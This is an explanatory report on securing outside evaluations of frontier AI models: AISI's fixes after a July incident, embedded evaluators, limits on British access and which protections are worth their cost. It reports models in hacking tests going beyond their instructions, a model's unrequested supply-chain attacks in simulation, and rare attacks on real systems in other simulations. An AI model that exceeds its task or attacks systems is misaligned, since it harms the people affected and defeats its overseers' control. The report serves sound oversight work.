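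AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October it announced that it had made all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this the first phase of the work.

AISI's first change was to make staff justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in its hacking tests on simulated networks. These tests lacked the detailed network controls that AISI already had in its other tests. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

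AISI also introduced the live monitoring it had promised. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, had called for this kind of oversight in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. He warned that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough.

The redesigned tests limit in advance what a capable model can do, in case it tries to exceed its instructions. AISI also promised to check that each task has a legitimate solution. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the model to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the task.

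AISI designed these changes to contain models, and they help less against spies. Tighter internet controls would make it harder to send stolen files out of a test system, whether the thief is a person or a program. Checking that tasks are solvable makes the tests more accurate but does little to prevent theft.

The changes stopped AISI's most dangerous tests for about two months, during which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AISI could still study Astra's unrequested supply-chain attacks because they took place entirely in simulation. Simulation protected real people from the attacks, but it can leave out something that a real attacker would use.

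AISI had not finished by October. Only "most" testing was covered, and in August AISI had also promised to search its past tests for similar behaviour. It was discussing an independent review with METR, but they hadn't settled the review's scope.

### Outsiders inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period. It is not clear how far either company has carried this out. The arrangement's value also depends on details such as who pays the evaluators and whether they can publish without permission.

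Embedding evaluators has the same security advantage as a visit, because papers and models can stay on the company's systems. It could also improve testing. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and see how employees use it before release, which testers with a few weeks of API access can't do. AISI concluded from its incident that capable agents used inside companies can cause harm without any public release.

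A foreign intelligence service could recruit or deceive an outside evaluator. To judge how much evaluators add to this risk, a company should compare their number with the number of employees who have the same access, rather than with its total headcount. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, but only 50 can use the model without safeguards. Giving ten evaluators the same access would increase the number of people to watch by a fifth.

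Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who review several companies could also inadvertently pass on what they learned at one company to another. A company could require its evaluators to work only for it, but experts are scarce, and this would leave fewer for other companies and make the evaluators more dependent on the company they are judging.

Embedding evaluators at the developer still leaves some information outside its network. Those who answer to METR or AISI have to tell their colleagues what they found, and if they do so by ordinary email, a hacker can read their conclusions without entering the developer's network.

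### The limits on British access

A developer can avoid the risks of sharing a model by withholding it. Anthropic gave AISI its original Mythos model in April 2026 but not a later version, Mythos 5.1. The White House reportedly asked for an American review first, and the stated reason was to protect American systems, not that AISI had poor security.

That reason makes some sense for a model that can find flaws in government networks, because defenders have more time to fix those flaws when fewer people have the model. The reason would apply even if AISI's security were perfect, so AISI couldn't regain access just by improving its defences.

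The delay also hurts defenders. AISI published its findings on the original Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts widely cited them, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI could not have published them so quickly if it had received access later.

An American review also takes up time that other testers could use. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the government has asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. If a British test lasting 20 working days could begin only after those 30 days, the developer would have to hold the model back for about 58 days. Few companies would want to wait that long, so the British test would probably be shortened or take place after release.

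In October 2026 a British minister said that AISI was testing the latest models. This suggests that any general restriction had eased, but we can't tell from "latest" whether AISI had Mythos 5.1, got models before their release or tested them with the safeguards off. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release later that year, so at least OpenAI was still sharing its newest models.

### Is security a reason or an excuse?

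Developers have reason to be cautious because they would bear much of the loss if a tester leaked their work, and they can't inspect every computer the tester uses. Charnock and colleagues, who want testers to have wider access, accept that a tester could leak the weaknesses of a safety filter or use a model that lacks safeguards to carry out an attack.

Some researchers argue that developers can probably manage these risks with technical, legal and physical protections from other industries. That is plausible for documents, since banks and drug companies have shared theirs with inspectors for decades. It is less certain for white-box access to frontier models, since outside testers were not known to have tested a closed model that way when the researchers wrote.

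Without early access, testers have to use the public version of a model, whose safeguards may hide what the model can do and whose usage limits may prevent them from running enough tests. By the time they find any danger, the public can already use the model.

It is harder to say how much danger a tester misses with ordinary early access. As far as is publicly known, AISI found universal jailbreaks and measured Astra's hacking skills without needing the model's internals. Tlaie and Farrell also acknowledge that black-box tests have produced promising results. The argument for deeper access is strongest when the model may be hiding something, because its answers are then least trustworthy.

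Secrecy can also protect a developer from criticism. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies. An outsider who can't run the same tests has to trust that a company hasn't published only its best results. Hurel and colleagues cite a warning from other researchers that overly strict access rules could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

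Governments are also tempted to keep their testing secret. The White House doesn't plan to publish its framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which safety advocates have criticised. Semafor's columnist thinks there is little to hide yet, but that the government would reasonably want to keep some knowledge of hacking private. Publishing which kinds of risk officials assess, and what happens when a model fails, would still reveal far less than publishing the test questions.

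One way to judge a developer's security objection is to ask what a thief would gain if the developer dropped it. A developer has a very good security reason not to let a tester download the weights. Once the developer has fixed the flaws, security is a much weaker explanation for objecting to the tester publishing a general conclusion.

### Which protections are worth the cost?

Expiring keys, hardware login devices and checks on internet access should come first, because they remove easy opportunities for a thief and barely affect the tests. It is also worth keeping the weights with the developer, provided the tester can run deeper analyses there, and keeping the most sensitive papers out of email, as several banks did after the OCC breach.

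On-site testing, embedded evaluators and enclaves reduce what a hacker could steal from the tester, but they make the tester more dependent on the developer or a chip manufacturer. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for protecting a developer's training methods or network plans, which would help a thief for years, but not for routine tests that already work through an API.

If a developer gives testers no access to a model, no one can steal it through them, but the testers learn nothing about it. Outsiders could still reach the model in other ways, as they did in April when they got into Mythos through a contractor's access.

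Testers need to do part of the security work themselves. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical measure on their list of protections to the developer, and no procedure or contract term to the tester alone. They do recommend that developers assess a tester's security before granting access, but only the tester can monitor its own email and keep its own computers up to date.

If three developers each assessed five testers, they would carry out 15 reviews. Tlaie and Farrell suggest that national authorities could certify testers instead, which would cut the number to five. But a demanding certificate could exclude small organisations, leaving fewer people to do the testing and fewer ideas about what might go wrong.

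Developers could also improve many tests by giving testers more time. Some dangerous behaviour is very rare, like the attacks on real systems in Irregular's simulations. If something happens once in 10,000 runs on average, a tester with time for 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 runs. A longer test keeps the key active for longer, which adds some risk of theft, but Charnock and colleagues identify staff time and delayed releases as the main drawbacks.
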